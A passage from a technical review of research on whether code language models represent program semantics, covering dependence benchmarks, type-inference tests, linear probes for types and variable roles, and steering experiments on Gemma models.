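| GPT-3.5 | 29% / 29% | 11% / 5% | 56% / 54% | 3% / 1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 31% / 31% | 12% / 4% | 39% / 33% | 15% / 5% |
| MagicCoder 6.7B | 30% / 29% | 3% / 1% | 32% / 31% | 5% / 2% |

Every model recovers far more of the control dependences. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to keywords such as `if` and `for`, which mark control dependence explicitly. The probes on StarCoder and Code Llama also did better on control dependence, but by a much smaller margin.

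The scores for data dependence are so low that they probably result partly from models misunderstanding the question. MagicCoder wrote a function that creates a counter, uses it to pick list elements and then increases it. When asked for the data dependences in this function, it answered that there were none. A model that writes such code presumably connects the counter's uses to the line that creates it, at least in some form. It may not associate the term "data dependence" with that relation, or it may fail to express the relation as pairs of line numbers.

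In another test, Nguyen and colleagues edited programs and checked whether the models' answers changed when they should. Code Llama had written a function that checks for prime numbers. After the researchers reversed both of its conditions, the function returned false for every number from 2 upwards. Code Llama still described it as a check for primes, failing to account for what the edited conditions do.

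Model size had no significant effect when DeepSeek-Coder was tested with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. When an edit changed a program's behaviour, each model's summaries changed by only about 9%. But the measure is not very sensitive. It compares the overall meaning of two summaries, so it rates "returns true if n is prime" and "returns true if n is not prime" as very similar.

In a related test, the models predicted a program's output. When an edit preserved the program's behaviour, their prediction stayed the same 64% to 69% of the time, again with little difference between sizes. This measures consistency rather than correctness, so a larger model could predict more outputs correctly without scoring higher. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how the three sizes compare at listing dependences, so their finding on size does not cover the results in the table above.

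### What reasoning training adds

In *CORE*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on control and data dependence. Their full benchmark has 12,553 questions about 180 functions in C/C++, Java and Python, and they report the main results on a subset of 1,584. Two researchers checked the labels by hand. The prompts define each relation and include five to seven worked examples, so a model is less likely to fail only because it doesn't know the term.

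In one type of question, the model must determine whether a dependence exists between two program elements and, if so, trace the chain of direct dependences that connects them. Another type requires listing all the sources that affect a given variable or line, and only a complete and correct list counts.

| Model | Reasoning | Data, F1 | Control, F1 | Data, correct traces | Control, correct traces | Data, complete lists | Control, complete lists |
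|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 88.5% | 92.5% | 90.4% | 92.3% | 49.4% | 75.7% |
| o3 | yes | 93.2% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 77.5% | 41.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, 671B | yes | 83.3% | 92.3% | 67.3% | 66.6% | 38.9% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3, 235B | yes | 82.3% | 89.0% | 65.5% | 59.2% | 21.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V3, 671B | no | 71.8% | 79.5% | 56.4% | 40.3% | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | no | 69.8% | 77.1% | 61.9% | 43.2% | 12.3% | 29.1% |
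| Llama 3.1, 405B | no | 63.2% | 70.3% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 3.0% | 5.4% |

DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason, so the two models have the same number of parameters. R1 scores 12 to 13 points higher than V3 on whether a dependence exists, and it produces more than twice as many complete lists for both relations. Qwen3 also beats V3 in every column with about a third of the parameters, so differences in training can outweigh a large difference in size.

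The lead of control dependence over data dependence is less certain than the F1 scores suggest. In this subset, the answer is "yes" for 49% of the control questions but only 35% of the data questions. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 66% on control and 52% on data, a larger gap than most of the models show. On traces, eight of the ten models Xie and colleagues tested are correct more often for data dependence than for control dependence.

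Scores for complete lists are low partly because the lists are long. Control questions have an average of 4 sources, data questions 7.7, and questions about information flow, which combines both relations, 17. A model that had a 92% chance of finding each source and never added a wrong one would complete about 72% of the control lists, 53% of the data lists and 24% of the information-flow lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actual scores are 76%, 49% and 27%, so it may be about equally good at finding individual sources for all three relations.

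Some difficulties depend more on the program itself. Scores on traces fall by 24% to 45% as the number of conditions in a function rises. Models also have trouble when a value comes from a later line. For example, `best` on line 4 of `running_max` can get its value from line 5. In such cases, Claude 3.7's F1 on whether a dependence exists falls by 49.5%. A model that mostly assumes earlier lines affect later ones would make this kind of error.

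These scores come from prompting, so they are not direct evidence about hidden states. The comparison between R1 and V3 shows what a model can work out in text, which may differ from what a probe can find in its hidden states when the model first reads the code.

### Types with and without familiar names

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. They used 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a language with strict types. The model is given a function and the types of everything it calls, and has to write the function's type. A second version of the test replaces all the informative names with meaningless labels, so `Int` might become `T1`. The program works as before, but the model can no longer rely on what names usually mean or easily recall the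 answer from the published library.

| Model | With names, reasoning off / on | Without names, reasoning off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 80.5% / 86.7% | 35.6% / 44.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% / 90.4% | 46.8% / 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.2% / 83.5% | 30.3% / 51.1% |

Reasoning helps more when the names are removed. Even so, every model loses at least 30 points without them, so a large part of each score depends on the names. Some of this loss may occur because the rewritten code is unlike anything programmers normally write.

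Larger models score higher on both versions. Qwen2 rises from 40.4% at 7B to 63.8% at 72B with names, and from 3.2% to 21.8% without. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rises from 55.3% at 16B to 80.9% at 236B with names, and from 16.0% to 36.7% without. The gains are somewhat smaller without names, at about 19 and 21 points compared with 23 and 26. This difference modestly supports the idea that scale helps more with familiar patterns, but the gains without names are hard to reconcile with the claim that scale does little for semantics.

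Extra training on code gives mixed results. It lowered a 22B Mistral model's accuracy from 19.7% to 11.2% on the version without names, but raised it slightly on the version with names. He and colleagues suggest that code training can make models rely too much on names. All three models they tested with extra training on mathematics improved on both versions.

### Call graphs and other tests from 2026

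In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,129 real programs and recorded which functions called which. They asked models to identify these calls, and tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder before and after fine-tuning on similar programs.

| Qwen2.5-Coder | F1 before | F1 after | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
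| 1.5B | 9.5% | 65.1% | 67.6% | 62.7% |
| 7B | 27.1% | 68.4% | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| 32B | 46.6% | 71.2% | 80.7% | 63.6% |

Fine-tuning shrinks the gap between the smallest and largest models on this semantic task from 37 points to 6, and recall is then nearly the same at every size. Li and colleagues attribute much of the small models' improvement to learning the task's conventions, such as how to write a function's name. However, the original prompt ruled out explanations, while the fine-tuned models write a short one before answering, so the improvement combines the effects of training and written reasoning.

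Without fine-tuning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 72.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.0%. These scores probably understate the models' knowledge of static semantics. One of Opus's typical errors was to list a call in a branch that the program did not take on that run. A static call graph would correctly include this call, because the program could make it on another input. Opus also sometimes listed the name of a class when the program created an object, which is a difference in notation.

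Reasoning still matters in newer models. *CordisBench* (2026) tests a related skill, predicting how a configuration change affects the parts of a running software system. The dependences between the parts fully determine the answers. GPT-5.6 Luna got 31.2% right with reasoning off and 85.4% at its default setting, where it wrote an average of 2,967 tokens of reasoning per question.

These tests make much of the earlier evidence out of date. Nguyen and colleagues' models found at most 5% of data dependences, while by 2025 o3 could list every source of a variable's value in 42% of cases. Code Llama failed to recognise equivalent programs, but some later models recognise them more than 90% of the time. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests and probably score higher.

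Some of the older weaknesses persist in a milder form. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that in slicing, which means picking out the statements that affect a chosen value, language models still omit relevant statements and include irrelevant ones. *CoRE* (2026), a different benchmark from the one by Xie and colleagues, tests models on the steps of a program's execution as well as its result. Some leading models predict the right output but get intermediate values wrong, so a correct answer about what a program does can come from a shortcut.

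## Evidence that decoders represent types

Linear probes give more direct evidence than prompted answers of whether a decoder's hidden states represent types. In a July 2026 study by Gorgone and Carcassi, linear probes recover some types almost perfectly from SantaCoder and Code Llama 7B. The scores fall steeply when the model has to infer a type that the code neither declares nor shows in a value. Code models still make type errors, and Gorgone and Carcassi cite a finding that failed type checks account for nearly 94% of compilation errors in model-written TypeScript.

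### A call with the function's name missing

Gorgone and Carcassi generated Java, type-annotated Python and unannotated Python versions of the same 90,000 programs. Names and values are random and differ between versions. The programs range from one-line functions to code with conditionals and loops, and they use eight types: strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each.

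Every program defines two functions that take different types of argument, then calls one of them with part of its name missing. In the paper's Python example, shown here with a question mark for the gap, the code is:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

`n` is an integer, so it can be passed to `f_a`, which adds 1 to its argument, but not to `f_b`, which takes the length of its argument. The missing letter is therefore `a`, and the result is also an integer. In the paper's Java example, the function that adds 1 comes second, so the answer is `f_b`.

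The model receives the code before the gap, then the code after it, then a marker that prompts it to write the missing piece. The probes read the hidden state at this marker. By that point even a decoder has processed the whole program, so it avoids the disadvantage that the attention mask creates in tests on earlier tokens. The marker is the same token in every program and carries no type information by itself, so any that a probe finds there must have come from the rest of the code through attention.

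At each layer, separate probes predict which function fits, the argument's type, and the result's type. Each probe trains on about 61,000 programs, far more than the 4,096 dimensions of a Code Llama hidden state, so it cannot succeed merely because there are more dimensions than examples. That was a risk when Anand and colleagues clustered hidden states.

### Types on display and types left to inference

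The table shows the best layer's selectivity for probes trained and tested on the same kind of code, with Code Llama first and SantaCoder second. Control scores are close to chance, which is 50% for two functions and 12.5% for eight types, so selectivity can reach only about 50 on the first task and 87.5 on the other two.

| Task | Ceiling | Java | Annotated Python | Unannotated Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
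| Which function fits | 50 | 50 / 47 | 47 / 43 | 12 / 4 |
| Argument's type | 87.5 | 87 / 87 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 85 |
| Result's type | 87.5 | 91 / 83 | 83 / 79 | 44 / 40 |

Code Llama's score of 91 is above the ceiling, which is possible only if the control probe did worse than chance. Differences of three or four points in this table therefore mean little.

The argument's type is easy to read everywhere. On unannotated Python, selectivities of 84 and 85 correspond to about 97% accuracy. In the example, the model has to connect the `n` in the call to the value `30328`, whose digits reveal its type. Training may not explain all of this accuracy. Even a model with random weights mixes earlier tokens into the marker's hidden state, and a probe might detect digits or quotation marks there. Gorgone and Carcassi report no random-weight baseline.

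Without annotations, Code Llama chooses the right function about 62% of the time and SantaCoder about 54%, compared with 93% or more with annotations. In Java, the word `int` appears both where the program declares `n` and in the header of the right function, so matching the two words is enough. In unannotated Python, the model has to infer from `x + 1` what type of argument the function accepts. Some of these calls may have no clear answer, since a function that only computes the length of its argument works on both a list of integers and a list of strings. If so, the highest achievable score on unannotated Python is below 50.

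Despite their low scores, both probes picked up a signal, though it is much weaker in code without annotations. Code Llama's probe for the right function, trained on unannotated Python, scores 12 there but 29 on both Java and annotated Python. SantaCoder's probe scores 4 on unannotated Python, 16 on Java and 25 on annotated Python. The models could still represent the choice of function in some other form, and comparing the probe results with the function that each model fills in would help to settle this.

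### Guessing between two results

Gorgone and Carcassi treat the result's type as a test of whether a model can make a simple inference, using the argument's type to work out which function fits and then what that function returns. In Java the model can skip this inference because `int y =` appears just before the gap, and annotated Python gives the result's type in the same place. The scores of 79 to 91 may therefore mostly reflect how well the models retain a type written a few tokens earlier.

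In unannotated Python, nothing beside the call gives the type of the result. But a selectivity of 44 still does not require the model to know which function fits. Suppose the hidden state records what both functions return, and the probe in effect picks one of the two at random. If the return types are independent and all eight are equally common, they coincide one time in eight. (They do in the example, where both functions return an integer.) The probe would then be right this often:

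$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{7}{8} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 56\%$$

That is a selectivity of about 44, the same as Code Llama's and slightly above SantaCoder's. A random choice between two functions would not fully explain the errors on unannotated Python, where the probes were often better at telling whether a type was a list than at telling what the list contained. Still, the score is weak evidence that the models work out the result of the particular call, and better evidence that they represent what functions return, for example that `len(xs)` gives an integer. Testing only programs whose two functions return different types would separate these possibilities.

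### From one language to another

A probe trained on one language and tested on another can show whether a model represents a type the same way in both. These are the selectivities, again with Code Llama first.

| Trained on | Tested on | Argument's type | Result's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | annotated Python | 77 / 68 | 45 / 70 |
| Java | unannotated Python | 73 / 64 | 4 / 15 |
| Annotated Python | Java | 61 / 48 | 84 / 77 |
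| Annotated Python | unannotated Python | 82 / 73 | 20 / 17 |
| Unannotated Python | Java | 47 / 73 | 45 / 53 |
| Unannotated Python | annotated Python | 83 / 86 | 74 / 54 |

Probes trained on unannotated Python identify argument types in Java with about 60% accuracy for Code Llama and 86% for SantaCoder, even though their training programs declare no types. Part of this transfer is easy because numbers look much the same in both languages. Lists are a better test because Python's `["a", "b"]` becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. When probes for result types are trained on unannotated Python and tested on Java, SantaCoder's probe still separates most of the simple types and most of the list types, but Code Llama's predicts "integer" too often.

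Transfer from Java to unannotated Python nearly fails for result types. Probes trained on Java score only 4 and 15, as one would expect if they had learned to detect the type written before the gap.

Scores peak about halfway through both models, at layers 11 to 13 of SantaCoder's 24 and layers 13 to 18 of Code Llama's 32. Ma and colleagues' probes for dependences did best in much shallower layers of the large models. The probes' different position in the input could explain the difference in depth, since the model may need several layers to bring type information to the marker at the end.

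*Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) probed variable types in three general-purpose decoders: Pythia 2.8B, GPT-J 6B and Llama 2 7B (the base model for Code Llama 7B). In each model, it found attention heads that link a variable's name to its declared type. A head counted only if it gave the type its largest weight in every example in Python, Java and Go. This work predates the paper by Gorgone and Carcassi, who write that, to their knowledge, no earlier interpretability work on code models directly targeted formal types or their representation across languages.

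Probes on the hidden states at the variable names classified types perfectly in the language they were trained on, and with 72% to 100% accuracy in the other two. When North and colleagues switched off the heads they had found, the accuracy of Llama 2's Python probe on Python fell from 100% to 55%, and that of the Java probe on Java fell from 100% to 85%. These heads appear to supply much of the type information, although the paper doesn't test the effect of switching off other heads.

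All the types in these programs are declared, so copying a word is enough to identify them, and the probes have a hidden layer and no control task. The results are therefore consistent with the high scores for declared types in TypeProbe but provide little evidence about type inference. They do suggest that Code Llama may have inherited some of its type representation from Llama 2. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) also reports steering experiments that suggest Python and TypeScript share a type-prediction mechanism.

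### Names that contradict types

Names such as `count` and `is_valid` suggest a type, so a model could rely on the name and ignore the code. To test this, Gorgone and Carcassi gave every variable and function a name that contains the wrong type, such as `var_str` for an integer. On unannotated Python, selectivity for the argument's type fell from 84 to 61 for Code Llama and from 85 to 76 for SantaCoder. Accuracy fell from about 97% to 74% for Code Llama and from about 98% to 89% for SantaCoder.

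Written types only partly offset the effect of misleading names. On Java, misleading names lowered Code Llama's score from 87 to 74 and SantaCoder's from 87 to 71, even though a declaration contradicts each name.

The errors suggest that misleading names make the true type harder to detect but do not replace it with the false one. The probes mostly confused integers with floating-point numbers, and one kind of list with another, while strings remained fairly easy to identify. Gorgone and Carcassi drew each false type at random, so a probe that relied only on the name would have spread its errors evenly over the seven wrong types.

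Part of the loss comes from the probes, which appear to have been trained only on programs with neutral names. On annotated Python with misleading names, SantaCoder's probe scores 70 when trained on annotated code and 77 when trained on unannotated code. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so they contain more type information than the lower score indicates.

A single misleading name seems to have little effect on larger models' answers to prompts. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, chose 317 variables whose types follow from nearby code in real Python projects. They removed annotations and revealing comments, then asked models for each variable's type when it had its original name, a neutral placeholder and a name that suggests another type.

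| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

No replacement for the original name changed performance by a statistically significant amount, though GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with a misleading name than with a placeholder. The same researchers found that names had a much larger effect when models had to choose which of two descriptions matched a piece of code. Names taken from the code for the other description cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 99% to 76%, while placeholders made no difference. Models therefore rely on names, but much less when the surrounding code determines the answer.

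Shen and colleagues changed one name at a time and left the others as clues, whereas Gorgone and Carcassi changed every name in the program. The Haskell test by He and colleagues replaces even the names of the types, and the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 81.9% to 52.7% on it. The three studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but misleading or missing names hurt performance least where the type is easiest to see.

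### Model size and the missing encoders

Code Llama 7B has more than six times as many parameters as SantaCoder, but Gorgone and Carcassi's results show little advantage from the extra size. On unannotated Python, the two models are level on the argument's type and four points apart on the result's type. Code Llama has a clearer lead in choosing the function, though both models score poorly. Misleading names hurt Code Llama more than SantaCoder on unannotated Python, but slightly less on Java.

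The comparison's original set-up split Code Llama's infilling marker into four ordinary tokens, so the model did not receive the marker it was trained on. Gorgone and Carcassi found the mistake after reviewers asked about tokenization, and fixing it raised Code Llama's accuracy. The published figures include the correction, but an error like this could easily be mistaken for an effect of model size.

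SantaCoder and Code Llama come from different developers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. He et al. tested a similar increase in size within one family, Qwen2.5. From the 1.5B to the 7B model, accuracy on Haskell types rose from 30.3% to 66.0% with the original names and from 6.9% to 21.3% without them. The 72B model reached 36.2% without names. The models were prompted to write complete function types, so a larger model may score higher by making better use of what it represents. Still, these results are a reason not to generalise from the near tie between SantaCoder and Code Llama, particularly for types that need inference.

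TypeProbe also tests no encoders, so it can't show whether decoders represent types better than CodeBERT does. The experiment would suit CodeBERT well because CodeBERT was trained largely to fill in masked tokens. A researcher could put a mask where the function's name is missing and probe the hidden state there.

Earlier type tests on encoders can't be compared directly with the decoder results. Karmakar and Robbes tested only whether models could detect misspelled type names, and GraphCodeBERT did better on this task with 100 training examples than BERT did with 10,000. Ma and colleagues' 2022 study of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT included a task on variable types, but it used different programs, a different kind of probe and a different score from the decoder tests.

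Encoders might well lose as much as decoders when names mislead. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to find code that matches a description and scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right code always comes first. Misleading names cut its score from 93 to 37. The score of GraphCodeBERT, whose training includes data flow, fell from 94 to 46. But informative names help a model match code to a description, so these losses are probably larger than they would be on a task about types.

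The programs in TypeProbe are also much simpler than most real code. They contain four basic types and lists of them, and they include the definition of every relevant function. Real programs define their own classes, put values of several types into one variable and call libraries whose code may not be in the model's input. Gorgone and Carcassi name subtyping, where a value of one type can stand in for another, as a next step. That would require a probe to recover relations between types as well as a label for each variable.

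## Evidence that decoders represent what variables do

A variable's type does not show what the program uses it for. In `running_max`, `x` and `best` are both integers if the list contains integers, but `x` takes each element in turn and `best` keeps the largest so far. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) probed five decoders with 2 to 12 billion parameters for information about what variables do. Linear probes recovered it from all five models, and did better than classifiers that used only the text. But when a small edit changed what a variable does, the probes usually still assigned the old label.

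### Eleven roles and the rules that assign them

The labels come from a list of variable roles that Jorma Sajaniemi, a researcher in the psychology of programming, developed from textbook programs in the early 2000s. Professional programmers later sorted variables into groups that were broadly consistent with the list.

In `running_max`, `best` is a most-wanted holder, `x` is a walker and `xs` is a fixed value. These roles are partly independent of the syntax tree and the dependence graphs. Replacing lines 4 and 5 with `best = max(best, x)` changes the tree and the graphs, but `best` is still a most-wanted holder. Without the `if`, `best` would hold the latest element and become a most-recent holder. Roles don't capture everything a program computes, since changing `>` to `<` leaves every role unchanged.

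Vasson and colleagues wrote a rule for each role and applied the rules, without running the code, to graphs of syntax, control flow and data dependence from the program analyser Joern. To count as a most-wanted holder, a variable normally needs either a comparison that decides whether a new candidate replaces the current value or a call to `min` or `max`. The rule must also account for every other write to the variable. A one-way flag must start as true or false, and later writes can only change it to the opposite value.

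Steppers and gatherers are harder to separate because both can use `+=`. A stepper changes by amounts predictable from the start, as in `i += 1`, while a gatherer adds data the program comes across, as in `total += x`.

The last column of the table gives the F1 score of each rule against the labels of a human annotator.

| Role | What the variable does | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | keeps its first value | `limit = 4` | 0.70 |
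| Stepper | moves through predictable values | `i += 1` | 0.72 |
| Walker | moves through a data structure | `node = node.next` | 0.88 |
| Follower | copies the old value of another variable | `prev = node` | 0.86 |
| Most-recent holder | holds the latest value read | `latest = read()` | 0.55 |
| Most-wanted holder | holds the best value so far | `best = max(best, x)` | 0.95 |
| Gatherer | accumulates values | `total += x` | 0.80 |
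| One-way flag | switches at most once | `seen = True` | 0.89 |
| Container | gains and loses elements | `queue.append(3)` | 0.77 |
| Organizer | only reorders its elements | `items.sort()` | 0.87 |
| Temporary | holds a value briefly | `tmp = items[0]` | 0.69 |

The rules assigned a role to about half of the 3.5 million variables in 126,926 C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby files. Three quarters of these labels are "fixed value". Only 1,499 are "most-wanted holder" and 724 are "follower".

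A human annotator checked the rules' labels for 660 variables, chosen to include rare roles and names that suggest a role. On this sample, the rules were right about 86% of the time when they assigned a role, but they missed about a third of the roles the annotator found. The study therefore treats some variables as lacking a role they have, which probably lowers the probes' measured scores. The probes also train on the rules' labels, so a high score means the probes agree with the rules, including any mistakes the rules make consistently.

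### Matched pairs and edited programs

A probe could do well just by detecting long functions with loops, where most-wanted holders tend to appear. To make this harder, Vasson and colleagues paired each variable that has a role with one that lacks it. The two variables share a programming language and kind of declaration, and are matched as closely as possible on the length of the surrounding code, the number of times the variable occurs, the number of loops and branches, and the spelling of the name. The test set has 4,238 pairs.

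The second test uses 1,698 edits that remove the role from the variable itself. In one example, changing `total += result` to `total = result` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder. In another, a variable that grew by a fixed step grows instead by an amount computed from the data, so it is no longer a stepper. Language models checked that each edit removed the role, but no human reviewed the edits and nobody ran the programs.

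The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, at four layers each. The table gives the range of scores across the five models, after averaging over roles and layers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen variable with the role gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Paired accuracy is the share of edits for which the original scores higher than the edited version, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both measures.

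| Predictor | AUROC on matched pairs | Paired accuracy on edits |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
| Probe on hidden states rebuilt by an autoencoder | 0.857–0.881 | 0.739–0.784 |
| Probe on 64 autoencoder features | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| One autoencoder feature | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |

The baseline for the edits is a text classifier that counts short character sequences in the code up to the point where the probe reads. It reaches a paired accuracy of 0.750, which is possible because many edits remove a typical string such as `+=`. The probes beat it by 6 to 13 percentage points, so the hidden states contain something beyond these surface cues, but the classifier's improvement over guessing is at least two thirds as large as the probes'.

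The result looks weaker still when the probes are used for yes-or-no classification. With a cut-off chosen on separate validation data, they classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as still having the role. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on originals and on edited versions, was only 0.61 to 0.64, which implies that they accepted at least 90% of the originals. For example, if an original scores 0.9 and its edited version scores 0.7, the probe ranks the two correctly, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it still mislabels the edited one.

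One likely reason is that the probes were trained only on matched pairs, not on edited code. They could learn to rely on cues that usually accompany a role, such as a variable being set to zero before a loop, and an edit to one line leaves those cues in place. The hidden states might still contain enough information for a differently trained probe to reject the edited versions. Training probes on some of the edits and testing them on the rest would show whether they do.

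The average over roles also hides large differences. AUROC for steppers ranges from 0.68 in JavaScript to 0.97 in Python, whereas gatherers and one-way flags score well in all four languages tested. The results for most-wanted holders are the most encouraging sign that the models represent meaning. The probes recognised 99% of those that use an `if` and 97% of those that use `min` or `max`, although the two forms have quite different syntax trees. But the text classifier was also good at this role. Average precision, a ranking score for which guessing gives 0.5 here, was 0.90 for the text classifier and 0.95 for the probes.

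### Neutral names and single features

Names such as `total` and `best` reveal a variable's role, so Vasson and colleagues replaced the variable's name with a neutral one in 1,100 pairs. The probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUROC of a classifier that used only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, and that of the text classifier fell from 0.740 to 0.723.

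This test is milder than the one in which Gorgone and Carcassi gave every variable a misleading name, because the other names and the comments stayed the same. A comment like "find the largest value" could still help. The yes-or-no answers were less stable than the rankings, changing for 11% of the variables with the role and 12% of those without it.

The lower rows of the table show results for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Probes recovered less information from the rebuilt hidden states than from the originals, and on the edits they did about as well as the text classifier.

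Individual features did worse and could be misleading. One in Gemma 3 4B, publicly described as "boolean data types", identified one-way flags on matched pairs with an AUROC of 0.949. On the edits its AUROC was 0.354, so it tended to respond more strongly after the variable had stopped being a one-way flag. The feature appears to track Boolean values in general, which are common around flags, so a test on matched pairs alone would have made it look like a representation of the role.

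### Where in the code the probe reads

The researchers inserted a mention of the variable after the relevant statement, for example `print(total)` on the line below `total += result`, and took all these scores at that mention. They also fitted separate probes at two places in the original code, using one layer about halfway through each model.

| Where the probe reads | Paired accuracy on edits |
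|---|---|
| The variable itself | 0.495–0.594 |
| The end of the statement | 0.790–0.915 |
| The inserted later mention | 0.856–0.920 |

The probes score close to chance at the variable itself, because a decoder processing `total` has not yet reached the `+=` or `=` that distinguishes the two versions. Scores slightly above 0.5 can come from edits to earlier code.

Probing these decoders a few tokens after a variable gives a paired accuracy of at least 0.79, whereas probing the same models at the same layer, but only at the variable itself, could suggest that they do not represent what it does. Probe position therefore matters far more than the choice of model, and any comparison with an encoder would have to account for it.

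The good scores at the end of the statement are reassuring because that code contains no inserted text. Scores are slightly higher at the inserted mention, perhaps because repeating the name leads the model to gather information about that variable, while the last token of a statement may have to carry information about several variables at once. At both positions, the decoder's hidden state cannot reflect later code, such as a line that resets a flag and so makes it no longer one-way. The rules take into account every write to the variable, so some of the probes' errors may be unavoidable at these positions.

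### Gemma 3 4B and 12B

Probes on the two Gemma 3 models, 4B and 12B, score almost the same on matched pairs, even though 12B has three times as many parameters. All five models score between 0.906 and 0.913 on these pairs, so 4B and 12B differ by at most about 0.007. On the edits, they could differ by up to 6 percentage points.

Size matters more when the model has to answer in words. Vasson and colleagues gave 12 models the definition of a role, the enclosing code and up to eight worked examples, then asked whether a particular variable had that role. Guessing would score 50%. With eight examples, accuracy rose with size in every family. Gemma 3 27B scored highest at 72.1%, while Gemma 3 12B scored 66.3% and Gemma 3 4B scored lower still. Qwen3 14B scored 68.1% and Qwen3 8B scored 59.4%.

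Before any renaming, the probes had a balanced accuracy of 83% on the 1,100 pairs from the renaming test. This is well above the accuracy of even the 27B model's answers, although the prompts used different pairs. It suggests that the hidden states contain more information about roles than the models' answers show. However, the probes had an advantage because they trained on thousands of labelled pairs and could learn the rules' conventions, while a prompted model had only a definition and eight examples. The prompted models were weakest on fixed values, most-recent holders and temporaries. The rules also agreed least with the human annotator on these three roles, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

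### Changing roles in generated programs

To test whether role information affects the code a model writes, Vasson and colleagues intervened on three Gemma models as they solved short Python problems. In one experiment, they picked autoencoder features associated with a role and removed each feature's direction from the model. They then checked whether the role disappeared from the model's solution in cases where both the reference solution and the model's normal solution contained it.

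| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with no intervention | 33 of 121 | 14 of 121 | 67 of 121 |
| Role disappears after removal | 41 of 91 | 72 of 109 | 131 of 187 |
| Role disappears and the program passes its tests | 2 of 91 | 4 of 109 | 15 of 187 |

Removing the feature for a variable's role often makes the role disappear from the program, but usually because the program no longer works. Removing randomly chosen features as a control produced working programs without the role almost as often. The difference was 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for all three models. On Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for most-wanted holders, such as a running maximum, eliminated the role in every case, but so did removing one of the random features.

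Adding features to create a role had weak effects. In Gemma 2 2B, adding selected features produced the missing role in 10% to 19% of cases. When the researchers chose an intervention strength that would not reduce the number of correct programs, the best strength was zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role. In the eleventh, directions from the probe and the autoencoder each produced one working program with the new role in five attempts, as did a random direction.

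Gemma 3 12B had more successes, but this does not show that its roles are easier to control, because it solved nearly five times as many problems as 4B to begin with and the strengths of the interventions that added features were not on a common scale. Gemma 3 4B solved fewer problems than the older and smaller 2B model, and some of its outputs contained a correct-looking Python line followed by text announcing a Java solution. Vasson and colleagues warn against attributing differences between the models to size.

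### Syntax and similarity in the middle layers

Roles concern single variables. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* looks for meaning at the level of whole functions, and at where in the model it appears. The researchers asked whether the layers where their AST probe did worst, around layer 9 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 36 of 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, represent what a function does, independently of how it is written. (The paper plots the probe's accuracies without stating them.)

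They compared functions in two ways. In the first, they replaced the names of variables with random strings and kept only functions that still passed their tests. In the second, they took solutions to the same problem in different languages, such as Python and Java. For each layer they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a function to get a single vector, then measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors a and b:

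$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In both comparisons, the score was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen. The layers where syntax is hardest to read fall within these ranges, so the paper calls them "concept layers" and concludes that they represent the logic of a program separately from its language.

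The similarity scores are weak support for this conclusion because hidden states often share a large common component, which can make the vectors of even unrelated programs very similar. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second entries, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the shared 10 dominates. Subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

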